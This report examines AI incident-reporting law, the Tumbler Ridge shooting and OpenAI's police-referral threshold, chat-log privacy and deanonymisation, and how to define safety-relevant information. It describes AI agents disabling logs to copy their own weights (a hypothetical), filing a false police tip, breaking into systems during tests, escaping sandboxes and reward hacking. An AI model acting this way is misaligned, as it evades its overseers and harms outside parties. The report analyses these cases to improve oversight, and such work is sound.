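Federal law could override both. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so developers must keep following the state rules unless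 Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own.

### One near miss under five rules

In a hypothetical example, a developer uses its own released model as an agent to maintain its servers. The agent finds a password, turns off the log that records its actions, and starts copying the model's weights to a rented server outside the company. The connection fails with 5% of the file copied. An engineer notices the gap in the log the next day. Nobody is hurt, and the copied fragment is useless.

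| Rule | Must the developer report it? | Reason | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No | The agent isn't a high-risk system, and it caused no listed harm | None |
| EU, Article 55 alone | Probably not | It caused no listed harm | None |
| EU code of practice | Probably, if the developer signed it | A model copied part of its own weights | 5 days |
| California | Probably | The model hid its actions from its developer | 15 days |
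| New York, from 2027 | Probably | Same reason as in California | 72 hours |

The developer could dispute each "probably". It could claim that a breach involving 5% of a file isn't serious, or that the agent switched off the log by accident and so deceived nobody. In New York, it could also delay the start of the 72 hours by taking longer to determine what had happened.

Neither state would require a report if the agent had left the log running, because it would have deceived nobody. Nor would either state require one if a human thief had stolen the entire file without anyone being injured. The code of practice would cover the theft, which is arguably the more dangerous event because the thief would have a working copy.

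Companies don't have to report most near misses with ordinary AI products under any of the five rules. Suppose a hospital's AI system wrongly sends a heart patient home, and a nurse notices and calls the patient back in time. The system's maker wouldn't have to report the mistake, even though the system could repeat it that night in another hospital.

### Passing information between governments

A government that receives a report must decide whether to tell other governments. Article 78 lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality, but it doesn't specify which information is worth sharing.

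Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes an answer for the British and American AI safety institutes, which belong to an international network of similar bodies. If sharing something would be useful, an institute should ask whether it contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. The answers put it in one of three tiers:

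- **Share by default.** An example is a definition of an AI incident. It reveals no company's secrets, and common definitions would make it easier to set up international reporting later.
- **Decide case by case.** An example is the detailed method an institute uses to test for a dangerous capability. More institutes could then run the test, but the method may involve drawing out the very ability it measures, which would help an attacker who obtained it.
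- **Share only with high trust.** An example is the result of testing a model before its release. A leak could help the developer's competitors or a rival state, and the developer might stop cooperating. An institute might still share such results with one trusted ally.

An item's tier can depend on its timing and level of detail. Pre-release test results move to the middle tier once the model is public, because they then reveal less about the developer's plans. Thurnherr puts reports of cyberattacks on AI companies in the top tier because they could show a thief where the company is weak, but suggests that less detailed versions could be shared more widely. A full account of the agent that copied its weights would probably stay in the top tier, while a one-paragraph warning that agents had switched off their own logs could go to every institute.

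The proposal is based on what benefits Britain and the United States, so it gives little weight to how badly another country needs a warning. Part of its case for secrecy also depends on companies cooperating voluntarily. Thurnherr notes that keeping their goodwill would matter less if the institutes could compel them to share. Even then, a leak could help an attacker.

### Too many reports or too few

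Supporters of broad reporting duties argue that narrow triggers miss precursors, the smaller failures that come before a disaster. Companies often object that broad duties would bury regulators in trivial reports. The bill New York's lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have required companies to report stolen weights, failed controls and models acting without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments replaced this with California's narrower list, in which only one trigger doesn't require harm.

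Overload is a bigger worry under some laws than others. The EU's high-risk rules will cover makers of hiring tools, medical devices and many other products, so a duty to report every near miss could produce more reports than national authorities could read. The state laws cover only a handful of developers. Even if the 30 or so companies the Commission wrote to in August each reported one near miss a week, they would file about 1,560 reports a year. A small team could read that many if the reports were as short as California's form.

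That estimate depends on the law's threshold for reporting. AI agents may try to get round a restriction many times a day, and a duty to report every attempt would be useless. The original New York wording dealt with this by requiring evidence of greater risk, although developers would have judged that evidence themselves. A reporting duty could also discourage developers from looking for failures, a problem Stein and colleagues noted with misuse statistics.

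A law could reduce both problems by requiring less information about near misses than about actual harm. A developer might send a four-line report within 15 days, with no user data and no penalty for the near miss. The authority could then ask for more only if several developers reported the same failure. This would combine California's short form with the EU's power to request information. The "strictly necessary" limit would apply to the second step, when the authority has a specific problem to investigate.

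## When should users' private conversations be passed on?

California's and New York's reporting laws make developers describe incidents to a state office, but they leave open whether a company should tell the police about an individual user. Companies mostly decide this under their own policies. Statistics about misuse can't show whether a particular person is dangerous, so companies use conversation logs, the most revealing data they hold. A log can show what a user wanted, how the user reworded a request after a refusal, and what the model finally answered.

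The same logs are also extremely private. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters to a partner, ask about their immigration status, manage their finances and do investigative journalism. Many logs describe people who never used the product, such as the partner.

### Scanning, human review and disclosure

Arguments about chatbot privacy often confuse three acts, each of which exposes a conversation to more people.

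| Act | Who sees the conversation | What usually leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Software | Routine monitoring |
| Human review | The company's reviewers | An automated flag |
| Disclosure | Someone outside, such as the police | A serious threat or a legal demand |

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company screens conversations and decides when to notify the police. Its scanning tools include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and lists of known harmful material. Trained reviewers then read flagged conversations in context, because software can miss what a user meant. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or send the case for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

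A company can disclose a safety concern without passing on the conversation. If OpenAI detects signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, it may alert the parent, sharing only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. It treats suicidal users differently from those who threaten others. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI directs suicidal users to professional help and doesn't contact the police.

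The police can also ask for data. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before handing over what a US user wrote, though a subpoena is enough for other account information. It makes an exception if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the data is necessary to prevent that harm.

A user who accepts one of these acts may not accept the next. For example, they might not mind software checking for threats but object to a stranger reading the conversation. Human review may also already involve disclosure to another company. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action from September 2026, which alleges that people at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent.

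### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small town of Tumbler Ridge in northern British Columbia. According to one family's lawsuit, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police.

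OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold (O'Leary, 2026). Employees had reportedly urged OpenAI to report the account (MobileSyrup, 2026). The company defended its decision by saying that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy.

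Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but says it found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) says 27 other people were wounded.

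In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for telling the police more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to contact the police. Mental health and behavioural experts were helping with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

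OpenAI's published threshold still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, so the main change is in what it accepts as evidence of that risk. Work on the new criteria had begun several months before the letter. The letter does not mention reviewing accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria, which would be one way to find similar cases.

In the spring, chief executive Sam Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", as The Next Web (2026) reported.

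In May, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators published the results of an investigation into ChatGPT that had begun in 2023. All four found that OpenAI had violated privacy laws, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne (2026), said that technologies such as AI are "fueled by the massive collection of data". The commissioner's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT* lists the federal complaint as conditionally resolved because of measures OpenAI had taken or promised, but British Columbia's regulator considered its complaint unresolved.

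Within a few months, Canadian authorities had criticised OpenAI both for misusing personal data and for failing to share it. These criticisms are compatible because the regulators were concerned with data about the public at large, while the failure to share involved one account that OpenAI's staff had already read and judged dangerous enough to ban.

### The lawsuits and the chat history

British Columbia announced on 21 September 2026 that it had sued OpenAI in California, where victims and their families had already filed claims. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the lawsuit: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." None of the allegations had been proven or tested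 in court.

The families' lawsuits also claim that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer was responsible for the decision and that the company put its reputation first. An OpenAI executive replied that it was "absolutely false" that this officer was involved in the original decision (Claims Journal, 2026).

OpenAI refused the province's request for the attacker's chat history. In court, the company also tried to keep the conversations sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications.

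On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected these arguments. She noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. OpenAI had also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts take the same view, conversations with a chatbot could have less legal protection than emails.

The judge allowed narrow redactions, including of tactical advice and instructions for making weapons or explosives. These redactions withhold material that could help another attacker, but much of what a troubled young user told a chatbot still becomes public. The judge considered ChatGPT's responses to that user central to the case.

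OpenAI's arguments for dismissing the lawsuits became public on 7 December. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company said ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI uses these figures to defend ChatGPT's behaviour, but they also suggest that the logs contained many warning signs. However, some refusals may have had nothing to do with violence, and OpenAI says it didn't know about the second account.

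### Where should the threshold be?

The argument for a lower threshold is that it could prevent some deaths. In this case OpenAI had already found the account and its staff had read the conversations, so it could have told the police without any further monitoring. OpenAI has said it would now refer the same account, which is good evidence that its old threshold was too high.

It is less clear that a call would have prevented the shooting. The attack came eight months after the ban, and OpenAI says it had seen no imminent plan. The outcome would have depended on what the police already knew about the user and what the law allowed them to do.

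A low threshold also means more false accusations. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology can't reliably distinguish a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*). Even an accurate filter would mostly flag harmless people, because real attackers are so rare. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, warns that biased monitoring tools could flag members of minority groups more often than others.

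Barez thinks a company can identify a credible threat only from patterns of behaviour across several sessions. Looking for these patterns might reduce mistakes, but the company would have to keep more conversations and link them. Privacy advocates want companies to keep and link fewer conversations. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger of the University of Vermont argues that data minimisation includes not keeping data longer than necessary.

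People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they think the police could read what they write. Someone with violent thoughts might then miss a suggestion to get help, although the Tumbler Ridge case shows that such suggestions don't always work. This is a prediction, but the people most affected could be those who most need someone to talk to.

Another objection is that a lower threshold would let more private conversations reach the police without a warrant. The police normally have to convince a judge before they can get a US user's conversations from OpenAI, but no judge is involved when OpenAI contacts them on its own initiative. Jenin Younes, a civil rights lawyer whom Kitson cites, argues that making companies monitor private chats could infringe constitutional rights.

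A company could reduce this problem by giving the police only the user's identity, the reason for its concern and the few messages that prompted it. The police would need a warrant for the rest of the history, except in an emergency. Each report would reveal less, which would make a lower threshold for reporting easier to justify. But an innocent user could still get a frightening visit from the police.

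Kitson also mentions proposals for independent bodies that would set reporting rules and assess threats. Such a body could review a case before the police learned the user's name. It would need to work quickly, and it would be one more organisation reading private conversations.

### Do therapists offer a useful comparison?

OpenAI told the court that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court established a therapist's duty to protect the threatened person in 1976, in Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The psychologist had alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man and released him, but nobody warned the woman.

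The law treats chatbots and therapists differently, even though people tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell a therapist. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Kitson that a chatbot does not currently have the "special relationship" with a user that a therapist has with a patient. OpenAI has made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

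Therapists also have training and professional obligations that AI companies lack, as Sharma points out. A therapist can question a patient in person and may have known them for years. A company's reviewer has an exact record of what the user typed, but may not be able to tell whether it is fiction.

The therapist's duty would also not cover some of the most serious threats, because it applies only when there is an identifiable victim. Someone planning to attack a school may never name one. OpenAI's new criteria do not require the user to discuss a target, so its voluntary policy now covers threats that the therapist's duty, which OpenAI rejects in court, would not.

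Therapists' duty to warn is an exception to strict confidentiality rules. Chatbot users have no equivalent protection, so a law that copied only the duty to warn would require AI companies to disclose some conversations without requiring them to keep the rest confidential. The duty also doesn't cover every claim in the lawsuits, because some are about what ChatGPT told the attacker. A therapist who helped a patient plan an attack would have done something much worse than fail to warn the victim.

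### Why removing names may not protect people

Removing the names from a conversation is an obvious precaution when the recipient doesn't need to know who wrote it, but the remaining details can still identify the writer.

In 2006, the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI cites this case in its court filing. AI models can now do much of the work of identifying people. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. A model with web search linked six of them to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

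Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

In October 2026, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%). Wen and Li could not calculate how often the models were wrong, because nobody had published the participants' real identities. So they created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit. The interviews hinted at who these people were without naming them, and the researchers asked AI models to identify the people.

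The five best set-ups named the right person about 47% to 48% of the time. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, only 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, but 89% to 97% were correct among the answers the models rated high-confidence. Someone trying to identify people in a large set of logs could therefore avoid most of the wrong guesses by keeping only the high-confidence answers.

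The researchers then took a sample of interviews in which models could identify the speaker and applied a standard defence, masking the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the sample.

These figures don't show how many ordinary chatbot users someone could identify. Everyone in the artificial set had a public web page, and the interviews were about their work. The 3.4% from the real interviews may be a better guide to people in general, but it counts only matches the researchers could verify. Chat logs can also cover months of a person's life, which gives a model more clues.

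The contents of a conversation may be private even if nobody can identify the writer. OpenAI told the court in its copyright case that its process for removing names and contact details does not remove confidential source code, trading strategies or medical details. It was trying to avoid giving news organisations and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations, so it had a reason to emphasise the risk, but the studies of re-identification support its concern.

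A federal judge nevertheless upheld the order in January 2026, according to The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* explains that the court relied on three safeguards: a smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting who could see the logs. The restriction on access is probably the most important, because it still protects users if the remaining details could identify them.

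OpenAI had proposed a narrower disclosure. It would search the sample for conversations connected to the plaintiffs' work and use software to categorise the rest, so that the plaintiffs could study general patterns without reading them. The news organisations estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were directly relevant. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample because the other conversations could help test OpenAI's defence that most people use ChatGPT for other purposes.

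## Can anyone decide in advance what is safety-relevant?

The court in the copyright case knew which defence the extra conversations might help to test. Anyone who limits data sharing to safety-relevant information has a harder task, because they must decide what is relevant before they know which questions will come up. A fixed list of what to share works well for familiar dangers, such as a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent. It can fail when a risk is new, when facts matter only in combination, when a safety result also reveals how capable a model is, or when the company holding the information would rather not share it.

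### Risks nobody has listed

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model submitted a tip claiming to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene. The tip went to spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police already had the tip in their records, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they learned of it only from Anthropic.

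Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round the limits of its web-reading tool

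By the company's account, the cases had minimal impact.

When Claude sent the tip, its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms, ABC News reports. Whoever wrote the instructions had thought of several ways an agent could do damage on a website, but apparently not that it might submit a made-up witness statement.

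Most legal reporting requirements apply only to serious harm, and the Frontier Model Forum's categories centre on attacks and large-scale dangers, so neither clearly covers a false tip that no detective read. Other definitions might have covered it more clearly.

| Definition | Would it cover the false tip? | What else would it cover? |
|---|---|---|
| An action that broke the model's instructions | Arguably not | Many trivial breaches |
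| A false statement to a public authority | Yes | Very little |
| Any form an agent submits without approval | Yes | Newsletter sign-ups and site searches |
| Anything that could change a safety decision | Yes, once someone had read it | Almost anything |

The definition based on forms looks the most practical, because software can detect a form submission without judging whether it is true or harmful. But without hindsight, someone drafting a rule in June would have had no particular reason to pick forms over phone calls, file uploads or calendar invitations.

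A company can avoid guessing which actions will be safety-relevant by listing what an agent may do and treating everything else as a possible incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks for something similar from outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Their prompts should state the targets and the permitted actions, and a monitor should alert a person and end the run if the model goes further. If Haiku's instructions had allowed it only to read pages, submitting any form would have triggered an alert. This approach suits agents with a narrow task but not ordinary chatbots, because nobody could list every permitted topic of conversation.

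A good definition also helps only if someone applies it to the records. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews one transcript in 20, it has a 5% chance of catching an event that appears in a single transcript, even with a perfect definition.

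### Facts that matter only in combination

Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker. Three facts are each 20 times as common among attackers as among other users: a newly issued payment card, questions about one company's login page, and bursts of activity at night. If the facts are independent of one another, each multiplies the odds by 20:

odds with all three facts = (1 / 10,000) × 20 × 20 × 20 = 0.8

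An account with only one of these facts has about a 0.2% chance of belonging to an attacker, compared with about 44% for an account with all three. If three companies each know a different one of these facts about the same person, none has a good reason to warn the others. Facts that tend to occur together would raise the chance less, but the problem would remain.

Investigators can combine facts within one company. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that its staff look at several prompts and answers together, because in cybersecurity a single prompt "might be malicious, might be ethical". A request to scan a network for weaknesses could come from an intruder or from the network's own security team. Klein said Anthropic had used this approach to identify a Chinese hacking operation.

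The same difficulty arises with a model's behaviour in training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a version of Claude was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. A single note would look like a harmless quirk. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic took both behaviours as signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly, and undid three days of training.

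Sometimes a company learns that its records are safety-relevant only after another company discloses a problem. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown flaw. This prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found three cases of Claude breaking into real organisations' systems during security tests. The earliest dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. A rule requiring Anthropic to share everything relevant in April would probably have produced nothing, because the company did not yet have a reason to look at those transcripts.

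### Results that reveal capability as well as safety

Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined this across dozens of language models. They took the models' scores on standard tests of skills such as reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to find the single factor that best explained the differences between models. Each model's score on this factor served as its general capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

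The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" compared AI models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Scores on many of the benchmarks, including well-known tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics, closely tracked general capability. Scores on tests of resistance to jailbreaks generally did not. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more. The paper mainly warns that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

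The finding also means that a rival could use a shared safety score to estimate a model's general capability. If the score and capability have a correlation of 0.9, the score accounts for about 81% of the variation in capability (0.9² = 0.81). A score with a strong negative correlation, as with weapons knowledge, is just as useful for this estimate.

Those models are now old, but later work supports the distinction between the two kinds of test. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They asked a model what it believed, then pressured it to say something else, and counted a lie only if the model contradicted its own belief. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A rival would learn less about a model's abilities from an honesty score of this kind than from a truthfulness test that also rewards knowledge.

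Better tests can't remove the overlap entirely, because some dangers are themselves capabilities. The causes of a safety problem can also be commercially sensitive. In August, Anthropic described deliberately training a model on 80 of its own flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. The model would then take harmful actions to get a high score. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Other developers can use the general finding to check their own environments for tasks that reward cheating. Having the 80 environments would let them check more precisely, but would also show them how Anthropic trains its models.

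### Companies that gain from a narrow definition

The company that holds a record is usually the first to decide whether it is relevant, even when disclosing it could bring a lawsuit or a fine. The affected organisations can also have reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic left the organisations' names and some details out of its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked it to. Both reasons are sensible, but outsiders cannot check whether the missing details matter.

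Anthropic judged the impact of these cases to be minimal, while the Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Both judgments can be right. The tip did no known harm because it went to spam, and ABC News notes that officials did not explain why it went there. A summary of the impact alone would have left out how much the outcome depended on luck.

Anthropic found the tip itself, told the police, briefed the White House, notified each government agency involved and published an account, so this case is not evidence of concealment. Companies that publish such reports may look worse than those that don't, which gives other companies a reason to define incidents narrowly.

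The Frontier Model Forum recommends that the companies that will have to report incidents help define which ones are reportable. These companies understand the technology best, but they also know which definitions would exclude their own embarrassing events. Their judgment can also be biased unintentionally. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use too long. Problems were arriving faster than staff could deal with them, and dismissing a warning took less work than fixing an environment.

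Recipients can have the opposite bias. A regulator that might later face blame for missing a warning has a reason to call everything relevant, especially if the loss of privacy falls on someone else.

### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations matter. An automated filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

- Correct flags: 95% of 100 = 95
- False alarms: 0.1% of 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
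- Share of flags that are correct: 95 / 10,095 ≈ 0.94%

More than 99% of the filter's flags are wrong, even though it sounds accurate, because harmless conversations are far more common than harmful ones. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 840 hours and read roughly 10,000 harmless conversations. For half the flags to be correct, the filter's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

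A second filter helps. If it keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, about 90 correct flags and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes that the two filters make different mistakes, but two versions of the same AI model might overlook the same things.

Anthropic has used a two-stage search on a much larger scale. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found the three break-ins it reported in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that when the company decided which records were relevant before that search, it mistakenly left out a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access. One of those tests contained a fourth break-in, from January.

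It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for review. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or greater severity. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The result is reassuring about break-ins, but it doesn't rule out problems that neither stage was told to look for. The 95% in the example above likewise applies only to dangers the filter's designers anticipated.

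### Remedies and what they cost

Several arrangements could make a poor initial choice less harmful. Each helps with some of these problems and has its own cost in privacy.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide intake, narrow release | New risks and scattered facts | One organisation briefly sees identifying details |
| Keeping data longer than it is shared | New risks and late clues | Hackers or courts could obtain old records |
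| Follow-up requests | Scattered facts and commercially sensitive results | Low for narrow questions, but it grows with each request |
| An outside judge of relevance | Self-interest and commercially sensitive results | One more organisation reads private records |
| Scheduled revision | New risks, after the first case | None directly, but longer lists mean more collection |

#### Wide intake, narrow release

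American aviation has collected safety reports this way for half a century. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake. Their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

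The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in its place. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that seems unsafe, without first matching the event to a list.

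NASA removes the reporter's identity in stages:

1. The report arrives with a strip that carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report, look for urgent hazards and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of having filed a report, and keeps no copy of the name.
4. Analysts remove or generalise other clues, such as the airline's name and the exact date, before the report enters a public database.

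NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached. For other events, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. This gives people a reason to report their own mistakes.

Reporting to the system is voluntary, so the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is. NASA doesn't verify most accounts and can't order anyone to fix a hazard. Once NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter, its analysts can no longer ask that person questions, even if a similar event later makes a detail important.

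An AI version would face two further difficulties. Aviation has many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so a description of an unusual training run could identify the company even without its name. Reports about AI may also contain the words of users who never chose to report anything.

The aviation system relies on people noticing their own near misses. A pilot who almost hits a mountain usually knows it, but there is no sign that anyone was watching when Claude sent the false tip at 11:27 p.m. A confidential channel would help employees report what they have seen, but companies would still need to search their records for incidents that nobody noticed.

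#### Keeping data longer than it is shared

A company can search only the records it still has. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 60 days, it would have lost the transcript of the false tip, which it discovered after 72 days. A 90-day rule would have saved that transcript but not the one of the January break-in, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic did not have to share either transcript outside the company in the meantime.

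The loss of privacy depends on whose records a company keeps. The false tip and the break-ins came from Anthropic's own tasks and security tests, so keeping those transcripts exposed little about users. Keeping every customer's conversations for a year would be far more intrusive, and a court could order the company to hand them over. A reasonable compromise would be to keep test and internal agent logs for a long time, users' flagged conversations for a shorter time, and other conversations only briefly. That compromise would miss some slow patterns among users, such as a gradual rise in emotional dependence.

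#### Follow-up requests

A short first notice leaves a regulator free to ask specific questions later. After the Philadelphia case, for example, it could ask every developer how many forms its agents had submitted to outside websites without approval. The regulator could then ask for the text of submissions to police forces or courts, with private individuals' names removed.

Companies should not have to report too much in the first notice. The Forum warns that if a reporting deadline assumes a company has already found the root cause, the company will either send an unreliable report or face an unrealistic burden. Follow-up requests solve this by letting the company send its analysis later. But they do little about self-interest, because the company still searches its own records and writes its own answers.

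#### An outside judge of relevance

An outside judge could look at the records that a company wants to withhold. Anthropic's dealings with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offer some support for this. While assembling files to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed. This is one case, and METR could judge only what Anthropic gave it.

A judge could reduce that dependence by choosing records at random. Suppose that 5% of the records a company has labelled irrelevant do in fact matter. If the judge reads 60 randomly chosen records from that pile, the chance of finding at least one mistake is:

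1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

So a small audit can reveal a company that routinely hides damaging facts, while exposing only 60 records. It can't reliably find very rare dangers. If one record in 100,000 matters, the judge would need to read about 300,000 records for the same chance of finding one. The judge would also need to be independent, which is difficult if the company chooses and pays the judge and can end the contract.

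#### Scheduled revision

Officials often change what they ask for after an embarrassing event. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). This prompted the first "action" by the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 16 October, the task force was telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

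Revising rules this way can make them fit the last incident too closely. A duty to report any form sent to a government agency would cover visa applications and false police tips, but not a false complaint to a hospital about one of its nurses. The Forum expects rules and institutions to become harder to revise if a major incident forces decisions under pressure.

A fixed timetable would allow calmer changes to the categories. Every six months, for example, companies and regulators could review the near misses that fitted no category and decide whether to add one. This approach would still miss the first case of each new kind, but could catch the second. They could also drop a category if it had produced no useful reports for two years. Otherwise the list would probably grow with each review, and companies would have to collect more and more data to comply.

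## Can a recipient get the safety answer without the data?

When an outside judge checks a company's records, one more party has read them. Some technical methods try to avoid this by giving the recipient only the answer to a question. For example, a regulator could learn how many accounts a developer had closed for phishing without seeing any of the accounts.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) named this aim "structured transparency". A system has structured transparency if it enforces rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

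### The five parts

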